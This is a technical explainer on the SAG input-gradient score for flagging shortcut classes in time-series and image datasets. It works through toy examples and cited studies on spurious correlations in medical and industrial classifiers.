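# Flagging shortcut classes in a dataset with input-gradient scores, and setting the threshold

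## What is a shortcut class, and why look for one before deployment?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. The models here are classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as an X-ray or a sensor recording, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" and "ill". Developers supply labelled examples instead of writing the decision rule, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model can therefore come to rely on any feature that improves the match, including one unrelated to the task. Researchers have studied this problem under names including spurious correlation, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to answer questions but was taking cues from the questioners' faces.

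Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, proposed a way to look for shortcuts in a trained model. Their method aims to find a shortcut class, the class whose training examples carry the shortcut. It computes a SAG score for each class and reports any class whose score exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.15.

### An X-ray and a metal press

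Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained classifiers to recognise the disease in chest X-rays, and many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. A classifier trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

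One cue was the small marker that shows which side of the body is which, because the two sources used different marker styles. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and moved further than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Shortcuts in time series, which are measurements taken in order, are harder to spot by eye. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that makes metal parts, and trained a neural network to tell defective runs from normal ones. The press ran at different speeds, which don't affect the quality of the parts but do change the friction and forces, and so the shape of the recorded curve. When defective and normal runs in the training data never shared a speed, the network reached an accuracy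 of 0.99 on the training data but only 0.66 on test data in which speed and defects weren't linked. Matching the speeds across the two classes before training raised test accuracy to 0.95, which shows that the recordings contained enough information to detect defects without the shortcut.

Researchers only partly understand why a network relies on the wrong feature. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, which is often the shortcut.

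### Why an ordinary test misses it

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the weakness of this method with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would score well on a test drawn from the same pictures.

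The same thing happens with real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports on a classifier trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Guessing would give 0.5. Ranking patients only by the average pneumonia rate of their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the first of these test sets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

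Careful data collection can still leave shortcuts in a dataset. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from one region and one research team, and the gap between internal and external results remained. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images from two scanners of the same make and model, which use laser pulses and ultrasound to map how tissue absorbs light. A network could tell which scanner had made an image with an AUC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the visible differences. Diagnosing artery disease from the same images was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77. When the training data linked one scanner with the disease, the diagnostic model did well only on test data that kept or strengthened the link.

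A missed shortcut harms the people who rely on the model's answers. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, gives the example of skin images pooled from a cancer clinic and a general one. Rulers often appear in the cancer clinic's images because doctors use them to track tumour growth. A model that learns to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer could miss cancer in phone photographs that have no ruler. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, argue that it is best to look for such risks before training or evaluating a model. A score that needs a trained model comes later than that, but can still be computed before the model is used on patients.

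### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement "this data has a shortcut problem" can stand for any of these:

- The dataset contains a shortcut.
- A given class carries it.
- The trained model relies on it.

Some of the confusion comes from papers using "shortcut" in different senses. Geirhos and colleagues use it for a decision rule, and refer to "shortcut opportunities" in the data. In the 2024 survey, the link in the data is called a spurious correlation, and the term "shortcut" applies only when a model bases its decisions on that link. Ibarra and colleagues use "shortcut" for the feature itself, which is the sense used here.

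A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular model ignores. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would have prevented it from using the position of the stars and moons, although another model relies on that shortcut in the same pictures. A model can also hold information that it makes little use of. When Bender and colleagues balanced their training data so that neither scanner was associated with the disease, the network's early layers still distinguished the scanners, but its diagnoses were about equally good on both. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* likewise treats how strongly a model encodes an attribute, such as a patient's age, as a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

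A dataset can contain a shortcut without having a clear shortcut class. In the COVID-19 data, the positive class is clearly the shortcut class, because arrows and similar annotations occurred only in the source of the positive images. In the metal press data, however, every run has a speed, and it differs between defective and normal runs, so either class could be called the shortcut class. Ibarra and colleagues tested the clear-cut case by adding a spike at the first time step of every training example in only one class. On GunPoint, a small benchmark of movement recordings, this lowered test accuracy from 90% to 49%.

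A score computed from a trained model measures, at best, how much the model relies on a feature. The other two claims are inferences from it. If the model reacts strongly to one feature throughout the examples of a class, an auditor may reasonably infer that the class carries that feature. Whether the feature is a shortcut also depends on the task and on where the model will be used. In the survey's example of bird photographs, the background is a shortcut if the task is to name the kind of bird, but the right evidence if the task is to name the habitat. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases by any calculation on the model. A low score may indicate that this model does not rely on the shortcut, but another model trained on the same data could still learn it.

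### From a gradient to a flag

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, say 0.9 for "defective" and 0.1 for "normal". Cross-entropy loss is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Here the loss is about 0.11 if the run was defective and about 2.3 if it was normal. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

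The input gradient measures how much the loss (or, in some methods, the model's output) changes per unit change in one input value, for a tiny change with the trained model held fixed. If raising the measurement at one time step by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03, the input gradient at that step is 3. A recording with 150 time steps has 150 such values, and software can compute them all in one pass. A large gradient at one step, with values near zero everywhere else, is a common sign that the model depends on that step, although researchers dispute how far to trust it.

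The SAG score condenses these values into one number, the share of a class's averaged input gradient that falls on the one time step where it is largest. The audit flags the class or the dataset when the score exceeds a threshold, ε. A flag means that a shortcut may be present. Such an audit has four possible outcomes.

| | The dataset has a shortcut | The dataset is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold: flag | Detection | False positive |
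| Score at or below the threshold: no flag | Miss | Correct pass |

A dataset is called "clean" if it is assumed to contain no shortcut. In experiments, this is usually the original data, before researchers planted anything. The detection rate is the share of datasets with a shortcut that the audit flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean datasets that it flags. An audit that flags 16 of 20 datasets with a shortcut and 3 of 60 clean ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a high detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

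A false positive rate can be measured over clean classes or over clean datasets. The two rates differ because Ibarra and colleagues flag a dataset if any of its classes passes the threshold. If a dataset had two clean classes, each with an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the dataset would have a nearly 10% chance of being flagged.

### What the auditor has to work with

Ibarra and colleagues designed their score for roughly the situation of someone who must approve a classifier before a hospital or factory starts to use it. This person has the training data and the trained model, but no clean copy of the data, no list of suspect features, and no test data from the place of use.

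The audit would be easier with a list of recorded attributes, such as the clinic, the camera or the year. The auditor could then check how closely each attribute is associated with the label and whether it can be detected from the inputs, as the method of Drenkow and colleagues does. But such records are often absent, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) note in *ShortcutProbe* that hand-made labels for suspect features are expensive and tend to miss subtle cues, such as a model's use of certain pixels. They could miss a spike at one time step for the same reason.

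Test data from the place of use would let the auditor check directly for a drop in accuracy. A test on data from some other outside hospital is weaker evidence than it seems. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one of their datasets to the other, so a model could rely on them and still do well in the external test.

Setting the threshold is the hard part because the auditor has no clean copy of the dataset. A clean dataset also has a score, since some time step always has the largest share of the gradient. A score of 0.17 is alarming if clean data of the same kind, with the same kind of model, seldom exceed 0.05, but ordinary if they often reach 0.2. The auditor doesn't have the null distribution, which is the spread of scores expected when there is no shortcut. Borrowing one is also difficult. Kraus and colleagues looked for time-series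 datasets with annotated shortcuts, found none, and had to make their own. The auditor therefore knows which row of the table the dataset belongs in, but not which column. Ibarra and colleagues knew both because they had the original of every dataset they altered and could check on which side of 0.15 each version fell.

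## How does the SAG score turn input gradients into a flag?

The SAG algorithm of Ibarra and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then hold it fixed.
2. For every training example, compute the input gradient of the loss at every time step.
3. Within each class, average these gradients one time step at a time, then drop the minus signs. The result is a value δ (delta) for each time step of each class.
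4. Divide the largest δ of a class by the sum of all its δ values. This is the SAG score of the class.
5. Flag the dataset if the score of any class exceeds the threshold ε.

Write g(i, t) for the gradient of example i at time step t, and n for the number of examples in class c. The three formulas are then:

δ(c, t) = | (1/n) · Σᵢ g(i, t) |, summing over the examples in class c

SAG(c) = maxₜ δ(c, t) / Σₜ δ(c, t)

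Flag if SAG(c) > ε for at least one class c.

Researchers used input gradients to measure importance long before the SAG score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any one image it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are given by the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the raw score for a class, dropped the signs, and drew one map per image for a person to look at. The SAG score instead uses the gradient of the loss and averages it over a whole class before dropping the signs. Both changes have consequences, and it is also disputed whether gradients reveal what a model relies on.

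### A toy example

Suppose each recording has five time steps and is labeled "defective" or "normal", and every defective recording in the training data starts with a spike. The table gives made-up gradients for two recordings of each class.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, recording 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Defective, recording 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
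| Defective, average | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Defective, δ** | **0.7** | **0.0** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** |
| Normal, recording 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Normal, recording 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Normal, average | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Normal, δ** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.3** | **0.1** | **0.2** |

The negative gradient at step 1 means that a higher first measurement lowers the loss on a defective recording, because it raises the model's confidence in the correct class. The δ values of each class happen to add up to 1.0, so the defective class scores 0.7 and the normal class 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the defective class.

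The published threshold of 0.15 would be useless here because any class with five time steps would exceed it. The largest of m numbers is never smaller than their average, so the score is always at least 1/m, which is 0.2 for five steps. It equals 1/m when every time step has the same δ, and reaches its maximum of 1 only when the whole averaged gradient falls on a single step. For a recording of 150 steps, the minimum is about 0.007, so a fixed ε is much harder to exceed for long recordings than for short ones.

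The score compares time steps within a class, using nothing from other classes, so it does not measure how far one class dominates, although Ibarra and colleagues describe it that way. If every gradient in the normal class were a hundred times larger, those gradients would be far larger than the defective class's, but the normal class's score would still be 0.3 because the factor of a hundred cancels in the division. The classes are considered together only in the last step of the algorithm, when the auditor checks whether any of them has passed the threshold.

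### Averaging first, dropping the signs second

At step 2 of the toy example, the two defective recordings have gradients of 0.2 and −0.2. The model responds to that step in both recordings, but δ is zero because the gradients cancel when averaged. If the auditor had averaged absolute values instead, δ would be 0.2 and the class's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.58.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses both orders of averaging and dropping signs. Its method shrinks large datasets by keeping only the time steps or sensor channels that matter to a classifier, so it also has to condense many per-example importance values into one value per feature. It gets those values by replacing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, rather than from gradients. Averaging first, as the SAG score does, gives less weight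 to features that push the model one way in some examples and the other way in others. Dropping the signs first favors features with large effects in either direction. The method computes both versions and keeps only the features that rank highly in each. In a synthetic test with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, its best variant kept 19 of the informative channels and none of the others. This result supports using the two orders together but doesn't show which is better alone.

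Averaging the gradients across recordings before dropping their signs reduces random variation that could hide a shortcut. Suppose a class has 100 recordings with 100 time steps each. At step 1 the gradient is −1 in every recording, and at each of the other 99 steps it has a size of 0.3 and a random sign. In the average, the random gradients mostly cancel and shrink to about 0.024 per step, which gives a score of about 0.30. If the auditor drops the signs first, those 99 steps stay at 0.3 each and the score is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.15, the auditor finds the shortcut only by averaging first.

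The same arithmetic makes the score depend on class size. With 10 recordings instead of 100, the random gradients cancel less completely and the score drops to about 0.12, even though the model and the shortcut haven't changed. The same threshold is therefore not quite equally strict for large and small classes in a dataset.

Averaging the gradients first can hide a shortcut whose sign varies between examples. Suppose a loose connector produces a spike at the first time step of every defective recording, upwards in half of them and downwards in the other half. A network can learn to respond to the size of the first measurement regardless of its sign. Slightly raising that measurement then makes "defective" more likely for the upward spikes and less likely for the downward ones, so the gradients at step 1 have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. As a result, δ at that step is zero, even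 though every defective recording contains the spike and the model depends on it completely.

### Shortcuts that keep the score low

Ibarra and colleagues designed their method for point shortcuts, which sit at one fixed time step. The table below shows what the formula gives for other shapes, assuming recordings of 150 steps and a model whose gradient falls only on the shortcut, evenly and with the same strength in every example. For the tone, the assumed gradient rises and falls with the wave instead.

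| Shortcut in the class | SAG score |
|---|---|
| Upward spike at step 1 | 1 |
| Spike at one of ten steps, varying at random between examples | about 0.1 |
| Raised stretch of ten steps | 0.1 |
| Steady tone throughout the recording | about 0.01 |
| Whole recording shifted upwards | 0.007 |

Only the fixed spike scores above the 0.15 threshold. A gradient spread evenly over k steps scores 1/k, so a shortcut that covers seven or more steps stays below the threshold no matter how much harm it does. The moving spike stays below it for a related reason. Each recording's gradient sits entirely on one step, but that step varies between recordings, so the class average has ten low peaks instead of one tall one, even if the gradients all have the same sign.

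Real networks may not match the table. A network that has to recognise a raised stretch might respond only to the jump at its start, by comparing two neighbouring measurements. The gradient then falls on two steps and the score is 0.5. So a shortcut that covers many steps can still trigger a flag, but whether it does depends on how the network detects it, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

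Spread-out shortcuts occur in practice. In the metal press data of Kraus and colleagues, an expert marked whole regions of the force curve that change with the speed of the press. The researchers' gradient-based explanations of the network's decisions concentrated on two regions in the middle of the curve.

Kraus and colleagues also planted shortcuts in four public datasets, only in the training data. In one version the shortcut was at a particular place in the recording, and in another it was a frequency present throughout. A convolutional network's average accuracy per class on the test data was as follows.

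| Dataset | No planted shortcut | Shortcut at one place in time | Shortcut in the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| FordA | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FordB | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

On FordA and FordB, the frequency shortcut did about as much damage as the point shortcut, which is localized in time. When the researchers planted both in the Sleep data, accuracy fell to 0.10. Training the network to ignore only the point shortcut raised accuracy to no more than 0.24, while training it to ignore both raised it to 0.48. An auditor who removes only a point shortcut could therefore leave most of the problem in place.

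In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small example in which every part of the model is known. The inputs are pure waves, slow in one class (around 1 cycle per second) and fast in the other (around 4), and each wave starts at its own point in the cycle. They wrote the classifier by hand. One filter lets slow waves through, another lets fast waves through, and the model compares how much comes out of each. An importance map over time steps for this model shows evenly repeating peaks, which tell a reader little about how the model works. A map over frequencies shows a single peak, at 1 cycle per second for the slow wave and 4 for the fast one.

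A wave-shaped gradient is about the worst case for the SAG score. Even if all the waves in a class were lined up, the highest step would hold only about 1.6/m of the total, hardly above the floor of 1/m. When the waves start at different points, the peaks of one example fall on the troughs of another, and the average is flatter still. An auditor could instead compute importance by frequency, as Kechris and colleagues do, and apply the same ratio to the result. That audit would need its own threshold, and it would do badly on a spike, which contains nearly all frequencies.

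### Poorly fitted examples count most

The average in the SAG score treats all examples of a class alike on paper, but the loss does not. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so that the loss is −ln p. The log-odds of the correct class are ln(p/(1−p)), a measure of confidence that keeps growing as p approaches 1. Differentiating both gives

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds.

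The factor 1 − p is the error that remains on the example. It is 0.4 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and 0.001 if the probability is 0.999. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, derive this relation for the internal numbers of a language model, but the same chain rule applies to input values. They also prove that the log-odds gradient, taken with respect to the model's raw class scores, has a length between 1 and about 1.41, however confident the model is. So at the level of the raw scores, nearly all the difference in weight between a well-fitted and a badly fitted example comes from the factor 1 − p. The rest of the difference depends on how strongly the raw scores change with the input.

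Training uses the same weighting. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a star that a two-class model misclassifies. The star changes the model's weights more if the wrong class had a probability of 0.9 than if it had 0.6. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to correct mistakes, but it can mislead in an audit, where the aim is to find out what the model does on a typical example of the class.

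For example, a class might have 100 recordings, 95 of which contain the shortcut, a spike. The model assigns this class a probability of 0.999 for each recording with a spike and 0.6 for each of the other five. Each recording's weight is one minus its probability, so the 95 recordings have a combined weight of 95 × 0.001 = 0.095, and the other five have 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the log-odds gradients are of similar size, the five recordings without a spike supply about 95% of the averaged gradient. A single mislabelled recording with a probability of 0.05 would have a weight of 0.95, ten times the combined weight of the 95 recordings with a spike.

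Whether this weighting hides the shortcut depends on the model. A recording without the spike may still have a large gradient at the first step, because adding a spike would fix the model's mistake. The badly fitted examples then help the audit. If the model reacts to the first step only when a spike is already there, the badly fitted examples hide the shortcut. The weighting also does no harm when the model fits all examples of a class about equally well, since a common factor cancels in the score. Such an equal fit is more likely when every training example of the class has the shortcut, as in the experiments of Ibarra and colleagues, than when only most of them do.

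Yu and colleagues measured how much the factor can matter in a different task. They taught a language model invented facts, then used gradients to trace each fact back to the training documents that contained it. In one of their harder settings, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. Averaging over all the words in a document also hurt the results, because only a few words carried the fact. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring word pieces in each document gave 30% with cross-entropy, and doing the same with log-odds gave 100%. These figures don't transfer to time series, but switching the SAG score from cross-entropy to log-odds would be easy and would stop a few badly fitted recordings from dominating merely because the model is unsure of them.

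### When both classes get the same score

The score is supposed to reveal which class carries the shortcut. For the simplest two-class model it can't. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability q for class 1. Let w be the list of weights and y the label, 1 or 0. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* works out the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

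g = (q − y) · w

Only the number in brackets differs between examples, so every gradient in the dataset is a multiple of the same list of weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this property to find the most damaging small change to an input from the signs of the weights.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the number in brackets is negative for every example of class 1 and positive for every example of class 0. Nothing cancels within a class. The averaged gradient is −a · w for class 1 and b · w for class 0, where a and b are the average errors on the two classes. Dropping the signs and dividing by the sum removes a and b, which leaves

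SAG(class 1) = SAG(class 0) = maxₜ |w(t)| / Σₜ |w(t)|.

Suppose the weights are 4, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with the large one at the step where defective recordings have a spike. If the average error is 0.02 on defective recordings and 0.10 on normal ones, the averaged gradients at step 1 are −0.08 and 0.40. Both classes still score 4/6, or 0.67, because in a model of this kind a feature that counts towards one class counts equally against the other. An auditor would see both classes flagged and could not tell which one contains the spike.

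This no longer holds with three or more classes, even for a linear model. Each class has its own list of weights, and an example's gradient is a mixture of the differences between these lists. The proportions depend on how much probability the model assigns to each wrong class. Because the mixtures can differ from class to class, the scores can differ too.

With two classes, any difference between the scores has to come from the network's nonlinearity, meaning that its response to a measurement is steeper for some recordings than for others. This can point to the wrong class. Suppose that the first measurement is 2 in every defective recording and 0 in every normal one, and consider two small networks, whose log-odds for "defective" are:

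Late-rising network: −3 + 6 · max(0, x₁ − 1) + 0.5 · (x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

Early-rising network: 3 − 6 · max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.5 · (x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

The late-rising network's output changes with the first measurement only above 1, and the early-rising network's output changes with it only up to 1. The two networks give the same probability for each training recording, but their scores are mirror images.

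| | Defective class (spike) | Normal class (no spike) |
|---|---|---|
| Late-rising network | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Early-rising network | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both networks correctly flag the dataset as containing a shortcut. But the early-rising network flags the normal class, so an auditor who relied on it would look for a spike in the normal recordings, which have none.

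## Do input gradients show what a model relies on?

Two networks can give the same answer for every training recording and still have different input gradients, so a gradient doesn't directly show what a model relies on. The SAG score works only if the largest gradients fall on the features that matter most to the model's decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on images, and the results seem to cast more doubt on gradient maps of single images than on a score that averages over a class.

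### Keeping only the pixels with large gradients

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a test called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels of each image, say the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. Make a second copy that keeps only the bottom 20%.
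3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means the pixels with large gradients hold more information about the class than those with small gradients, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The test needs new networks because the original has never seen masked images and might fail on them just for being unfamiliar.

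Ordinary networks did poorly except on pictures of house numbers, where the result was positive. On pictures of clothing, the gradients did no better than a random ranking. On two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the result was negative whenever fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. These tests used the gradient of the raw class score. Shah and colleagues repeated the photograph tests with the gradient of the loss, which the SAG score uses, and ordinary networks still failed when fewer than about 30% of the pixels remained.

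Networks did much better after adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible. With 20% of the pixels kept, three common image networks had results of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

DiffROAR tests reliance imperfectly because it measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, which may use different features from the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and built a dataset in which they knew which features the network used.

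### Feature leakage

Each image in that dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit alone.

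The gradients of ordinary networks were nevertheless large in both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this explanation, they fixed the digit at the top of every image, and the gradients of ordinary networks then fell almost entirely on the digit rather than the pattern. Five other explanation methods also showed leakage when the digit moved and none when its position was fixed.

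They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset, where each input has several blocks and the evidence sits in a randomly chosen block from the first half. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose loss gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the others. In an experiment with ten input values, where the evidence was always among the first five, the gradients of an ordinary network gave equal weight to all five, while those of an adversarially trained network picked out the value that held the evidence in each input.

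### What leakage does to a class average

Leakage is a serious fault in a map of one image, but it often makes no difference to the SAG score, because the score uses gradients averaged over a class. The ten-value example shows this. In the ordinary network, every example's gradient is spread equally over five positions, so the class average is too, and the score is 0.2. In the adversarially trained network, each example's gradient is on just one of the five positions, and which one varies between examples. If all five are equally common and the gradients have the same sign and size, the class average is again spread equally over the five positions, and the score is again 0.2.

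A point shortcut corresponds to the case where the digit stays at the top, in which Shah and colleagues found no leakage. Their photograph results are weaker evidence against the score than they first appear, because an object's position varies from one photograph to another, while a spike at the first time step is always in the same place.

Leakage can even help. If a few recordings in the shortcut class lack the spike, a leaked gradient at the first step adds to the peak in the class average. But it can also do harm in two ways:

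- **The wrong class may be flagged.** Normal recordings can have a large gradient at the first step because of the spike in defective ones, as in the early-rising network.
- **The peak may shrink.** Evidence for other classes can draw gradient to many other steps. If those steps together have more than about 5.7 times as much gradient as the spike, the score drops below 0.15.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) supports the contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It studies attacks that use gradients to reconstruct faces from a recognition model, and finds that the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. An auditor could train such a model for the audit, but it might rely on different features from the model that the hospital or factory plans to use. In Shah and colleagues'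 experiments, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

Other work tries to make gradients more stable. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), gradient maps are harder to disrupt when the network's loss changes little under small changes to its internal numbers. That stability is useful, but as Shah and colleagues point out, a stable map can still be wrong, since a map that is identical for every input is perfectly stable.

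*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) is about training a model to ignore features that people have marked as irrelevant. The usual method penalises the gradient on those features, but this works poorly if the gradient is small at the training example and large just beside it. The proposed method penalises the largest gradient it can find nearby. The SAG score can also miss large gradients near a training example, because it takes the gradient only at the example itself.

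### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts, which DiffROAR was not designed to find, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three kinds in image data: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. The models estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named a dog's breed. The researchers compared "spurious" models, whose predictions switched to the linked class when the signal was added to an image, with "normal" models, whose predictions rarely did.

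They used three measures, each based on the visual similarity of two maps:

- **Known-signal detection** compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that a spurious and a normal model give for the same image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
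- **False alarm** compares the maps that the two models give for the same image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model looks as if it relies on the signal too.

A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. As a rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. Plain gradients gave these values:

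| | Tag: hand | Tag: knee | Tag: dogs | Blur: hand | Blur: knee | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | not given | not given | not given |

Gradients marked the tag fairly well in models that used it, and mostly missed the blur. But they also marked the tag in models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal models' maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the spurious models' maps did, 0.76 against 0.71. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

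Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, provided the user looks at images containing it and asks about the class linked to it. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose those images, but the SAG score still meets both conditions because it covers all the training examples of every class. Known-signal detection is therefore a more relevant measure for the score than cause for concern. The blur remains a problem, as do spread-out shortcuts in time series.

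The false alarms are less directly relevant to flagging shortcuts in a dataset. If a tag appears in only one class of the training data and the model ignores it, a flag would be wrong about the model but would correctly identify a shortcut in the dataset. If the tag appears in every class, the flag would be wrong about both.

### How much do two clean models differ?

The cause-for-concern values are hard to interpret. By the rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the spurious model's maps looked different from the normal model's. But two normal models may also have different maps, and none of the measures compares two normal models.

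In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) compared the loss-gradient maps of models trained with and without shortcuts. They planted four shortcuts in a set of chest X-rays, imitating dust on the lens, a change of colour, a lens effect and a faulty sensor. Each one lowered test accuracy from about 94% to between 34% and 36%, close to guessing among three classes. The distance from a clean model's maps was 10.5 to 11.7 for the models with a shortcut, and 9.7 for a second clean model trained in the same way. The standard deviations were about 2.5, so these distances overlap heavily.

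So a shortcut can ruin a model while changing its gradient maps little more than retraining does. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the same image, helped with the sensor shortcut, giving a distance of 15.9 compared with 7.5 for the second clean model, but it did little for the other three shortcuts. The SAG score averages over different recordings instead, which may also remove some of the random variation. An auditor can check how much remains by training the same network several times and comparing the scores.

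### What people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions.

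Participants who didn't know about the signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among participants who knew about the signals. Only one group had a median below the midpoint, at 2. That group knew about the signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has defined with example images.

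### Why an unused tag can have a large gradient

Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the false alarms arose because all their models had ordinary training, which Shah and colleagues had found often produces gradients that mark the wrong features. But leakage alone doesn't quite explain why the gradients mark the tag. Leakage puts gradient where useful evidence appears in other images, so it would mark the tag only if hands or dogs appeared in the same spot there.

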